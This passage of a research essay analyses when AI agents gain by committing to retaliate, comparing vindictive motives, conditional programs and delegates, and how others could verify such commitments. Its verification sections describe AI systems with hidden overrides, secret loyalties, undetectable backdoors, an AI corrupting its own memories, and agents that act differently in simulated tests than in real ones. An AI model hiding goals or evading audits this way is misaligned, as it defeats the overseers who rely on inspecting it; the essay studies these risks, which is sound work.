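When agents can commit only through their preferences, evolution leads to this same weight of −0.2. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton prove that if agents can also commit to fixed actions, a population that always makes the ordinary choice of 4 is stable too. This population and the spiteful one are only neutrally stable: no newcomer does better against them, but some do equally well and can drift in. For example, spiteful agents choose about 4.17 against each other, and an agent that always chooses 4.17 earns the same as they do.

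An agent with preferences has to work out its best response to each opponent, while a committed agent just repeats one action. If working out a response lowers an agent's payoff at all, the tie breaks and the only equilibrium left is the fixed action that ordinary players would choose, without spite or altruism.

This supports the argument, with two reservations. The model's preferences are constant attitudes, not responses to a wrong. A fixed action also protects an agent from pressure but can't reward or punish what the other player does, so the model doesn't test conditional code directly.

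### When a general motive is simpler

The result can reverse when agents play many different games. A committed agent may need a separate action for each game, while an agent with preferences can use a single weight in all of them.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton simulated populations of ten agents that played two versions of the game, and penalized each strategy for every separate number it used. When the penalty was high enough, the populations settled on preferences, which were spiteful if one version was strongly competitive and the other nearly neutral, and altruistic if one was strongly cooperative and the other nearly neutral. In one set of runs, spite took over once about a tenth of the games were strongly competitive, even though the rest were mildly cooperative. When the two versions were nearly identical, a single fixed action did well enough in both to win.

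The simulations show that simplicity can favour a motive, but they give little indication of how often it will. The researchers set the penalty at roughly the lowest level at which preferences almost always won, which was 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out best responses. They accept that this ratio may look unrealistic, but reply that an agent develops its reasoning once and has to learn a new rule for every new situation.

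Complexity can also count against conditional code. The paper's closest equivalent to such code is the "secret handshake", a strategy that imitates the existing population but cooperates with its own kind. Dekel and colleagues' finding that stable outcomes must be efficient depends on newcomers like this. If the handshake carries a larger complexity penalty than a fixed action, it can't get started in a population that makes the ordinary choice, because it earns at most the same payoff there before the penalties are subtracted.

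A similar pressure might operate when developers train AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training may find an intrinsic wish to punish more easily than a strategy of working out when punishment is useful. It adds that this wish could become excessive, because if the threat of a very harsh punishment deters every agent during training, no agent carries out the punishment and training never corrects its harshness.

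But this is mainly a reason to expect training to produce vindictiveness, whereas the argument is about what an agent or designer should choose. For a designer who can write A's code, the two-line program is about as simple as a setting for *v*. Vindictiveness is also more complex than the single weight in the model, because a vindictive agent has to recognise when someone has wronged it.

### Precision and gaps

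A program can specify when to retaliate, how hard, and when to stop. B gains 3 by attacking and loses 7 to full retaliation, which is more than deterrence requires. Suppose A retaliates at half strength, which lowers A's payoff by 1.5 and B's by 3.5. B then ends up with 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by staying away, and A ends up with 5.5 instead of the 4 it would get after retaliating fully. If a fifth of potential attackers ignore threats, A averages 9.1 with this program and 8.8 with full retaliation.

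The program could also cancel the retaliation if B returns the 3 it took. B has no reason to attack on those terms, because it would finish with the 5 it already had.

A vindictive A might not moderate its retaliation in either way. If its satisfaction is proportional to the harm it does, whenever half-strength retaliation is worth the loss, full retaliation is worth more. It may also still want to retaliate after B has repaid. A designer with enough control over A's goals could make the satisfaction level off at half strength and vanish once B has paid, so code isn't the only way to get this precision, though each such condition makes the motive more like a program.

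A precise program can leave gaps. The two-line program responds only to attacks, so it does nothing if B instead bribes A's supplier to stop deliveries, even if this moves the same 3 from A to B. Transparency makes the problem worse, because B can read the program and search for a harmful act that it doesn't cover. B may need to find only one, however many acts A has listed.

A vindictive A doesn't need a list of acts to punish, because it responds to whatever it regards as a wrong. B may find it hard to predict what A will resent, but that also makes it hard for B to find an act that won't provoke A.

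A could fill the gaps with a general instruction:

> If B takes anything from A by any means, find a way to leave B with less than 5, and then stop.

To follow this, A has to recognise harm in unfamiliar forms and plan a response to it, much as a vindictive agent would. But A doesn't want to hurt B for its own sake, so it stops once B has less than 5. The most serious difficulty for the argument is probably that, in an open-ended environment, A may need something that works very much like a motive to punish, though it doesn't need to enjoy punishing.

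### When others can read goals but not code

Conditional code deters only those who can tell what it will do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider players who see only part of each other's programs. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, and nobody randomises, the possible outcomes are just the Nash equilibria of the original game.

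Winter and colleagues found that hiding preferences has the same effect, so opacity alone does not favour vindictiveness. A vindictive motive has the advantage over conditional code only if B can learn what A wants but not how A's code works.

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), players know how altruistic their opponents are but don't read their code. A player can still change how others treat it by changing how much it values their payoffs.

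It is less clear how B would learn A's goals. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton cite results showing that players who meet repeatedly can, under certain conditions, learn each other's preferences. But over repeated meetings B would also see how A responds to attacks, and could learn A's policy without knowing the motive behind it. Agents may also disguise what they want. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, models agents that evolve the ability to signal false preferences.

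Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network's millions of parameters mean nothing to another agent, and propose writing strategies as ordinary source code that a language model can interpret. A motive inside the network would be just as hard to read, so B might find it easier to check a short program that controls retaliation from outside the network. The case that favours vindictiveness is therefore fairly narrow. It might arise if A had a short, explicit list of goals and a very complicated system for pursuing them.

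Vindictiveness has a clearer advantage in durability. After an attack, a vindictive A wants to keep its desire for revenge, while an A with its original goals would rather delete the retaliation program. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects preferences to last longer than other parts of an agent's policy, since agents generally try to preserve them.

### Programs that do not recognise each other

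If A and B both use conditional code, their programs might misjudge each other and fight when both would have cooperated. This seems to happen less often than one might fear. Oesterheld showed in his 2022 note that four quite different programs cooperate with one another in the prisoner's dilemma: FairBot, PrudentBot, his own simulating program, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation would imply the other's.

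The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against all four. PrudentBot can also be too strict. It cooperates only with programs that would punish a constant defector, and the simulating program fails to punish a defector with a small probability *ε*. If *ε* is 5 percent and PrudentBot requires punishment to be at least 99 percent likely, PrudentBot defects, and each program gets about 1 instead of 2. They would cooperate if PrudentBot required 95 percent or less.

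Lenient programs can do worse. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets a lenient program that cooperates unless it can prove that FairBot will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in the proof system they use, FairBot defects and the lenient program cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and the lenient program gets 0.

The proof uses a symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it is the one that defects.

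For some other pairs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Suppose a program cooperates because its own search for a proof fails. FairBot will cooperate only if it can prove this failure within its length limit, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. FairBot might therefore defect against a program that cooperates with it.

These failures affect programs that respond to other programs. In the deterrence example, A's program responds to the attack itself, as a vindictive agent would, so it doesn't have to recognise anything about B's code. The risk is greater in the division example, where a misunderstanding can leave both players with −5.

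### Conditional code can support extortion

Code makes an extortionist's threats as credible as a defender's. In the division example, A could submit a program that always insists. If B reads that program, B's best response is to yield, and the result is (8, 2).

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that agents can end up in conflict even when their programs can read each other. In its example, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither person gets anything.

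Suppose each person expects the other's program to demand its own favourite slot but give way to a program that never compromises. Given that expectation, each does best to submit a program that never compromises. Because both expectations are wrong, one program insists on slot 1, the other insists on slot 2, and the two people don't meet.

The researchers propose programs that check whether their default choices would clash and, if so, renegotiate. In the example, both could switch to slot 3. Under mild assumptions about what players believe, such programs guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the division example, the guaranteed payoff would be 2, which is much better than −5 but no more than an extortionist's victim receives.

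Competition among programs might help select better outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma and found equilibria with full cooperation, with partial cooperation and with none. When they simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, every population reached full cooperation. This encouraging result may not carry over to the division example, because both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer cooperation to mutual defection, while the extortionist prefers 8 to the 5 it would get by sharing.

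Vindictiveness can also support (5, 5), (8, 2) or (2, 8), so none of this is a reason to prefer it. Conditional code may make a vindictive motive unnecessary without making A any safer from extortion.

### Threats created by simulation

Predicting others can build trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In one example, a woman considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. Without simulation, she expects the company to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, then in one equilibrium she does so five times out of six and the company cheats only 7 percent of the time. She then gains $16,250 on average, and the company gains $25,000.

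But simulation can also enable new kinds of harm. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that would be worth 100 to each of them. One will protect the profits with a password. The other could steal them by guessing it, but would go to jail after a wrong guess, so he doesn't try. If he can easily simulate his partner's choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so each misses out on 100. A program written to deter ordinary attacks might not cover this kind of theft.

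The ability to simulate the other player can also hurt the player who has it. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which one of A's two actions is better for A whatever B does. When B can't predict A, A takes that action and gets 1, while B gets 2. If B can simulate A first, A can commit to its other action, because B will then respond in a way that suits A. A then gets 2, and B's payoff falls to 1.

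The same can happen in the division example, where two players who can't predict each other may average 4.1 each. If B always simulates A before choosing, A does best by insisting every time, and B gets 2.

These results assume that the simulator always responds optimally to what it learns, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits how widely the results apply. A vindictive B might treat A's demand as a wrong and insist anyway. If A could foresee this, it would have no reason to make the demand. B could get the same protection from a program that insists whenever A's program always insists. In either case, they end at (−5, −5) if A has already committed itself and can't respond.

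### Comparing a motive, a program and a delegate

A vengeful delegate can respond to wrongs that A didn't foresee, as a vindictive A would, but only with the powers that A gives it, such as control of a single weapon.

| | Blunt vindictive disposition | Conditional program | Vengeful delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credibility** | Requires others to know A's goals. A has no wish to remove it after an attack. | Requires others to know what the code will do. Something must stop A from deleting it after an attack. | Requires others to know the delegate's goals. Something must stop A from recalling it. |
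| **Precision** | Low. A may retaliate more than deterrence requires and continue after B has made amends. | High. The code sets the trigger, the amount and the stopping point. | Moderate. A limits the delegate's powers, but the delegate chooses how to use them. |
| **Coverage of unforeseen cases** | Wide. A responds to anything it regards as a wrong and looks for new ways to retaliate. | Narrow, unless the code includes a general instruction. B can search the code for gaps. | Wide, but only within the powers that A has given it. |
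| **Cost of error** | Potentially large, because revenge can affect all of A's decisions. A can use everything it knows to avoid mistakes. | Limited by the amount set in the code, but a faulty trigger causes the same mistake every time. | Limited by the delegate's powers, but A may see a mistake and be unable to stop it. |

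## Verifying that another agent will really retaliate

A desire for revenge, a retaliation program and a vengeful delegate all protect A only if B believes they are real. In the deterrence example, B holds back only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is at least 3/7, and seeing some of A's code may not convince it of that.

### Four things to check

B has to establish four things:

1. **The disposition is in the code.** The program or goals that A has shown must really lead to retaliation after an attack.
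2. **This code is what runs.** A could show one program and run another.
3. **Nothing overrides it later.** A might contain a hidden switch that restores its original goals, its owner might be able to veto retaliation, or a successor with no taste for revenge might replace it.
4. **A will have the means to act.** A sincere avenger is harmless if B can destroy its weapons first.

A retaliates only if all four conditions hold. Suppose B is 80 percent sure of each one, given that the earlier ones hold. B then puts the chance of retaliation at 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. This is just below the 3/7 needed to deter it, so B attacks. B would hold back if it were about 81 percent sure at every step.

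A can make up for weak evidence by threatening more harm. If B is only 50 percent sure at each step, it puts the chance of retaliation at about 6 percent. B then holds back only if retaliation would lower its payoff by at least 48, instead of 7.

### Why agents have a reason to fake

Suppose a fifth of attackers ignore threats. An ordinary A gets 7 and a vindictive A averages 8.8. A vindictive A with a secret override averages 9.4, because it deters just as many attackers but gets 7 instead of 4 when deterrence fails. Every agent that wants to deter others therefore has a reason to add one.

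B can work this out too. If it cannot detect overrides, it will assume every agent has one and will attack. Agents with overrides then get 7, while a truly vindictive agent gets 4. They would all do better if none of them could hide an override.

A may not know that it has an override. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that has changed its goals and suspects that its earlier self planted a virus to restore the old ones, then corrupted its memories of doing so. It uses a lot of computing power to look for the virus because it no longer wants its old goals. Such an agent could pass any test of sincerity, so B can't rule out an override just by establishing that A is sincere.

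### Reading an agent's goals

Others can check for a disposition most easily if A's goals are in a form they can read. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might rewrite its code to make its goals more obvious, and that many AIs might come to favour goals that are easy to verify. An AI that wants to keep the rest of its code private could submit its code to a program that reports only the AI's goals.

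The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A language model inspects an agent's private code inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor protected from the rest of the machine. The model releases only a score and a hash of the code. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.

Inspecting an agent can verify that it will retaliate only to the extent that the inspector understands how the agent works. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that early discussions assumed elegantly designed AIs, whereas current methods may produce systems as opaque as human brains. AIs would also differ from one another more than humans do, and humans evolved to coordinate with each other, so humans might even be better than AIs at showing that they are honest. Advanced AIs could later redesign themselves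 to be easier to inspect if this got them better deals.

Leskelä also considers an arbitrator, a much more powerful system that agents would build together to verify one another's intentions. It could take a lot of resources and might still fail, because even small systems can be hard to understand. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, for example, has only 302 neurons, and researchers still can't explain most of what they do.

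Some commenters on the analysis were more hopeful. One thought that examining a large neural network might be easier than hiding intentions in it. Another suggested that agents needn't understand each other's networks, because B could run a copy of A in an invented situation and watch what the copy does. The worm may be a poor comparison because researchers can't run a copy of it. They know how its neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are.

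Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how well an AI auditor finds hidden behaviours. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. The auditor made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue. Tools that examine the network's internal activity did worse.

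If B could detect fakes 58 percent of the time and never mistook a genuine avenger for a fake, A would do better to really change its goals as long as fewer than about 37 percent of attackers ignored threats. At 35.5 percent detection, this limit falls to about 26 percent. These detection rates are probably too high for overrides, because the auditor reliably found traits that show up in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, whereas an override does nothing until someone attacks.

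Other research also suggests caution about verifying an agent's dispositions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that audits based only on a model's responses mostly missed a narrow hidden loyalty, and that knowing whom the model favoured helped the auditor only a little. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can plant a backdoor in some kinds of network that nobody can reliably detect, even with access to every weight.

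### Proving which code runs

B can use remote attestation to check what A is running. A's processor signs a statement containing the hash of the code it has loaded. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that measures an agent's code, its language models, its policy and the inputs it receives. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) discusses agents that check each other's measurements before working together.

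Attestation shows which code A is running, but B also needs proof that this same code will retaliate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains how a hash can connect the attestation to the proof. The sealed inspector reports the hash of code that retaliates, A's processor reports the hash of the code it is running, and B compares the two hashes without seeing the code.

Many agents don't run on such hardware. For these, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes running the recorded inputs through the model the agent claims to use and comparing the outputs. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to each action a proof that it complies with an agreed policy. Both methods are more useful for checking what an agent has already done than for telling B what A would do after an attack that hasn't happened, which is what B needs to know.

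### Overrides outside the code, and the means to act

Leskelä warns that even if A's code is fully readable, A may have secretly changed something in its surroundings before B looked. For example, A might have set up another machine to shut A down if it ever starts to retaliate, and nothing in A's code would reveal this.

B must also verify any helpers or successors that A relies on to retaliate. The monitor in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent's model, tools and instructions just before it runs, but does not repeat the check for agents that the request reaches later. One commenter on Leskelä's analysis suggested that an agent could commit to using a particular network, for instance through a blockchain, so that verifying that network would be enough.

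B must also check whether A can retaliate. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough without evidence of its capabilities. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that an attested agent can acquire new tools without anyone noticing. Presumably, it could also lose tools unnoticed. *When Agents Handle Secrets* mentions a system that can automatically revoke an agent's capabilities, which would leave A unable to retaliate even though its code had not changed.

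A simple automatic device avoids some of these problems because it has few parts to inspect. Leskelä considers such devices well suited to destructive threats, but adds that whoever built the device may have arranged the surroundings so that it fails. A delegate may be just as hard to inspect as A itself, unless A trains it for this one task and lets B watch the training.

Leskelä expects threats to be harder to verify than offers of cooperation, because verification often takes work from both sides. An agent that expects to gain from an agreement will help with verification, but the target of a threat can refuse to inspect the agent making it. In the deterrence example, once A is vindictive, B is better off knowing, because it would get a payoff of only 1 by attacking. But if B can show in advance that it won't inspect A, A has no reason to become vindictive, and B can attack and get 8.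 Even if B is willing to inspect A, doing so takes time, and B may attack before it has finished inspecting.

### Judging by past conduct

B could instead look at how A has responded to earlier attacks. Miller and colleagues expect an agent's actions to reveal its goals, since it can hide them only by sometimes acting against its own interests. A's record becomes a less reliable guide if A can edit its goals. B may still be able to guess the direction of any change, because A would edit them to influence others.

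Leskelä's main worry is that an agent might keep its word when little is at stake but break it when the stakes rise. Similarly, A might accept a loss of 3 to look vindictive but refuse to lose 100. A commenter replied that if good conduct at low stakes proved little, fewer agents would bother to fake it, which would make it better evidence. These two effects should balance somewhere, so an agent's record would be some evidence of how it will act at high stakes, but not conclusive evidence.

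### When programs see only part of each other

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues' result about partly visible programs shows how much damage hidden overrides can do. In their model, a program receives a set of probabilities for which program it is facing, rather than reading its opponent's code. If both players can secretly swap in a program that acts differently, and neither randomises, only the Nash equilibria of the original game remain.

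To prove this, suppose a player could do better by changing its action while the other player's action stayed the same. The player could then switch to a lookalike program that takes the better action. The other player's program couldn't detect the switch, so its response would stay the same.

In the division example, this rules out sharing equally at (5, 5), because each player would secretly insist. In the deterrence example, peace survives if every attacker responds to threats, because A then never has to retaliate. But if even a few attackers ignore threats, A gains by switching to a lookalike that doesn't retaliate. An override is a secret change of this kind, and once B expects it, A's threat no longer deters B.

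Duclaux and colleagues observe that testing a program on sample situations has the same weakness. If A can tell simulated attacks from real ones, it could retaliate against every simulated attack and still let a real one pass. This limits the usefulness of the proposal that agents run copies of each other.

They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperated if the probability that it was facing a suitable partner reached a threshold, much as B holds back once the chance of retaliation reaches 3/7. When the threshold was 80 percent, no population cooperated fully if the programs' information removed 47 percent of their uncertainty about whom they were facing, but every population did at 48 percent. When programs required certainty, only full transparency was enough. The figures depend on the game and the programs, but the sudden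 jump suggests that a small improvement in inspection can sometimes make a large difference.

A program that acts on probabilities, cooperating when it sees an 80 percent chance that its opponent will cooperate, can be exploited in a way that a program requiring proof of cooperation can't. Similarly, if B leaves alone any group in which at least 3/7 of the agents are vindictive, the non-vindictive agents in the group get the same protection without ever having to retaliate.

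### Noisy readings of another agent's disposition

Winter and colleagues study players who can read each other's dispositions but sometimes get them wrong. They wanted to explain television games such as *Split or Steal*, in which two contestants talk for 30 seconds and then each secretly choose whether to share the prize or try to take it all. Other researchers had found that contestants' choices in the American version were correlated, as if the contestants could partly read each other's intentions.

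In the model, a self-interested player always cheats in a prisoner's dilemma, while a reciprocator cooperates if the other player looks like a reciprocator. A reciprocator identifies the other player's type correctly with probability *p*. Players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets −4. Against a reciprocator, a self-interested player averages 5 − 4*p* and another reciprocator averages 4*p*² − *p* + 1, so being a reciprocator is better only if *p* is above about 0.69.

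At *p* = 0.8, in one equilibrium each player chooses to be a reciprocator with probability 25/49. Both players then cooperate about 17 percent of the time and both cheat 65 percent of the time. Winter and colleagues swap these two figures, but their formulas give the values above. If the players' actions were independent, both would cooperate only about 7 percent of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the deterrence example. Suppose B attacks whenever A looks harmless, and each of B's readings is correct with probability *p*. If every attacker responds to threats, a vindictive A averages 4 + 6*p* and a fake averages 10 − 3*p*, so being vindictive is better only when *p* is above two thirds. If a fifth of attackers ignore threats, *p* has to be above three quarters.

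But B won't always follow its readings. If B were certain that every agent was vindictive, it would dismiss any contrary reading as a mistake, and agents could then add overrides without risk. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995, in a related result, that even slight noise in observing a commitment can eliminate its value.

A mixture of vindictive agents and fakes can preserve some of the value of deterrence. With *p* = 0.8 and a fifth of attackers ignoring threats, there is an equilibrium in which three quarters of agents are vindictive. The attackers who respond to threats leave an agent alone if it looks vindictive, and attack five times out of eight if it doesn't. Both kinds of agent average 8.2, compared with 8.8 for a vindictive agent if readings were perfect and 7 if nobody were vindictive, so noise removes a third of the gain from deterrence in this case. Noise also allows a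 worse equilibrium in which B ignores its readings and nobody becomes vindictive.

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li 2026) finds a more pessimistic result for promises. In one example, a borrower offers a rate of interest and may later default, in which case the lender gets her assets. A borrower with larger assets has more to lose by defaulting, so her promise is more credible. If the lender knows what her assets are worth, a borrower with assets of 0.75 can earn 0.25, while one with assets of 0.24 can earn only 0.16. If the lender knows only that her assets have one of these two values, she earns 0.16 in either case. More generally, disclosure helps only if it rules out the least credible type.

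Li's result may not carry over to threats. B's decision in the deterrence example depends on the average chance of retaliation, so a few fakes don't ruin everyone else's credibility. The result also depends on borrowers being able to reveal something about themselves through the terms they offer, and A's threat has no such terms.

### A simple motive or a long program

A short program is probably the easiest to inspect. Another agent can read a two-line program that retaliates after any attack, or run it and see what happens. A long program with many conditions is much harder to check, because one obscure exception may cancel the retaliation.

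A desire for revenge can be simple to write down, but B also has to check that the rest of A's system acts on it. If A is a neural network, there may be no line of code that states the desire. A general taste for revenge might be easier to detect because it could show in small quarrels, whereas a program that responds only to serious attacks gives B nothing to observe beforehand. But this could also make it easier for A to advertise the motive by staging a few quarrels.

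A desire for revenge has a clearer advantage over a retaliation program when B worries that A's retaliation might later be overridden. A vindictive A wants to stay vindictive, so it has reason to look for hidden switches that could turn off its desire for revenge and to build successors that share that desire. If A has only a retaliation program, B has to check every way A might escape from it after an attack. In either case, A's owner might still veto the retaliation.

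### Whether openness invites exploitation

Transparency can also expose weakness. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the surrounding fields if they are unsure which it is. An AI known to be unable to lie will say the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Depending on how much it would lose from a raid and from the castle's destruction, the AI may do better if everyone knows it can lie.

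The same problem arises with A's ability to retaliate. If every agent is vindictive but only half have working weapons, B leaves them all alone as long as it can't tell which are armed. Once the armed agents can prove they are armed, B attacks the rest, and the agents' average payoff falls from 10 to 8.5, even though no agent has lost any weapons.

An inspection may also show B where A keeps its weapons and how to disable them. A sealed inspector that reports only whether A can and will retaliate would avoid this.

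## False alarms and retaliation that cannot be called off

Even if A proves that it will retaliate after an attack, B may fear that A will also retaliate when there has been no attack. In the examples so far, A always knew whether B had attacked it. In practice, A has to infer this from sensors, messages or logs, which may be faulty or tampered with.

### How errors weaken deterrence

Let *d* be the probability that A detects a real attack, and *e* the probability of a false alarm when B holds back. A retaliates whenever it perceives an attack, which lowers B's payoff by 7. B therefore expects 5 − 7*e* by holding back and 8 − 7*d* by attacking, and it holds back only if

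*d* − *e* ≥ 3/7

Suppose A detects 90 percent of attacks but also retaliates in half of peaceful encounters. B then gets 1.5 on average by holding back and 1.7 by attacking, so it attacks. An agent that retaliates indiscriminately has *d* equal to *e* and deters nobody.

If A deters B, A averages 10 − 3*e*, which is more than the 7 it would get without retaliating. But suppose retaliation starts a war that lowers each side's payoff by 60. B is then easier to deter, because *d* has to exceed *e* by only 5 percentage points. However, A now averages 10 − 60*e*, so it gains from the disposition only if *e* is below 5 percent. This limit falls to about 4 percent if one attacker in a hundred ignores threats and A detects every attack.

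At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, A averages 9.4 per encounter, compared with 7 for an agent that never retaliates. But the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Suppose the first false alarm destroys A, so that it gets nothing in that encounter or afterwards. Over 100 encounters, A would then expect a total of about 628, compared with 700 for the agent that never retaliates. The disposition would still be worth having for up to 74 encounters.

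A can lower *e* by requiring stronger evidence, and this is often worthwhile even though A will miss more real attacks. Suppose retaliation means the war that lowers A's payoff by 60. With a trigger that catches 99 percent of attacks and gives false alarms 5 percent of the time, A's expected payoff is 7, no better than if it never retaliated. A trigger that catches only 60 percent of attacks but gives false alarms 0.1 percent of the time still deters B, and A's expected payoff is 9.94. An agent determined to punish every wrong would choose the first trigger despite its lower payoff.

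Successful deterrence also makes each alarm less likely to be real, because attacks become rare. Suppose B attacks in one encounter out of a thousand, and A's sensor detects 99 percent of attacks (*d*) and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of encounters without an attack (*e*). Only about 9 percent of the alarms are then real.

### Punishing mistakes in repeated games

Much of what game theorists know about punishment and error comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version the political scientist Robert Axelrod used for his computer tournaments around 1980, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0.

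The harshest strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. This is a strong deterrent if nobody makes mistakes. But if each player's move goes wrong 1 percent of the time, about 87 percent of pairs will make a mistake within 100 rounds and end up punishing each other permanently.

Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, also handles mistakes badly. If one of two such players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting. They then average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead them both to defect. In a long enough match they average 2.25, the same as two players who choose each move by coin toss, even if mistakes are rare.

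The deterrence example has a similar problem if B is also vindictive, because B sees A's mistaken retaliation as an unprovoked attack. If each side answers 99 percent of the blows it receives, one false alarm leads to an average of 100 blows. If each ignores a third of the blows it detects, the average falls to about three.

Generous tit for tat forgives some defections at random. With errors at 1 percent, two players who each forgive a third of defections average 2.97 points per round. At that rate of forgiveness, a player who deliberately defects once gains 2 points immediately, then has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round, so the player breaks even on average. Forgiving more often would make deliberate defection profitable. According to the philosopher Patrick Grim, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that generous tit for tat, rather than tit for tat itself, wins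 out in simulated populations where errors occur.

In contrite tit for tat, a player that has defected by mistake accepts the other's punishment without retaliating, so both are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Contrition did even better when the other players had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

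But contrition requires a player to know that it was in the wrong. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out that the contrite strategy depends on public information about each player's standing, and treats errors of perception as a separate problem. After a false alarm, which is an error of perception, A thinks its retaliation was justified, so it isn't contrite, and when B hits back, A sees a second attack. Generosity works better here because neither player has to know who made the mistake.

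Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the surviving code of all 63 entries. Without errors, tit for tat won 63 percent of 25,000 repetitions, and players cooperated 75 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance that each move would flip, cooperation fell to 65 percent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit for tat but has routines for breaking out of alternating or mutual defection, came tenth.

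The winner under noise, however, cooperated only 61 percent of the time, less than the average player and less than tit for tat, which cooperated 70 percent of the time. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is a little unfair, since the entrants might have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors. They endorse a set of principles from *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), a study of more than 45,000 tournaments. These principles include retaliating quickly in short matches and being generous in noisy ones.

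Transparency may help agents avoid some of these mistakes. Rand and Fudenberg led a laboratory experiment in which players' moves sometimes went wrong but everyone could see what the others had intended to do. Players cooperated about as much as in games without errors, and most responded only to intentions. If B can read A's code, it can recognise when A harms it by accident. But retaliation after a false alarm is deliberate, so B would also have to see that A acted on a mistaken belief.

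A can also use B's code to check its own alarms. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program for noisy games that learns the other player's regular behaviour and uses it to judge whether an unexpected move was an accident. If A has read B's code, it does not need to learn B's habits first. If nothing in the code would make B attack, an apparent attack is more likely to be a sensor fault, unless B has a hidden override.

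All these strategies assume that players survive a mistake and meet again. Later generosity can't recover the 60 that A loses in a war, so any forgiveness has to come before A retaliates.

### The doomsday machine, Perimeter and Petrov

Nuclear strategists have faced the same problem with far more at stake. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character argues that the Doomsday Machine must be impossible to untrigger, because this rules out human meddling. But one deranged American general orders the attack that sets it off, and the machine retaliates even though his government is trying to call the attack back.

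The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter. Thompson (2009) described it in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* with the help of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on it. According to *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (ABC News, 2009), officials had to switch it on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them, it tried to contact the country's leaders, and it moved toward retaliation only if it could not reach them. Even then, it did not launch anything by itself. It gave launch authority to one person in a hidden bunker, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

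The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly have made Soviet threats more credible. It might still have made false alarms less dangerous, since leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch at the first warning. Schelling argued similarly in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that forces able to survive an attack help protect against war by accident or false alarm.

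On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that a report from him could have led the leadership to order immediate retaliation. A program designed to act on the system's warnings would have acted on this one. Schwartz and Horowitz also worry that automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much, might lead the next officer in Petrov's position to believe the machine.

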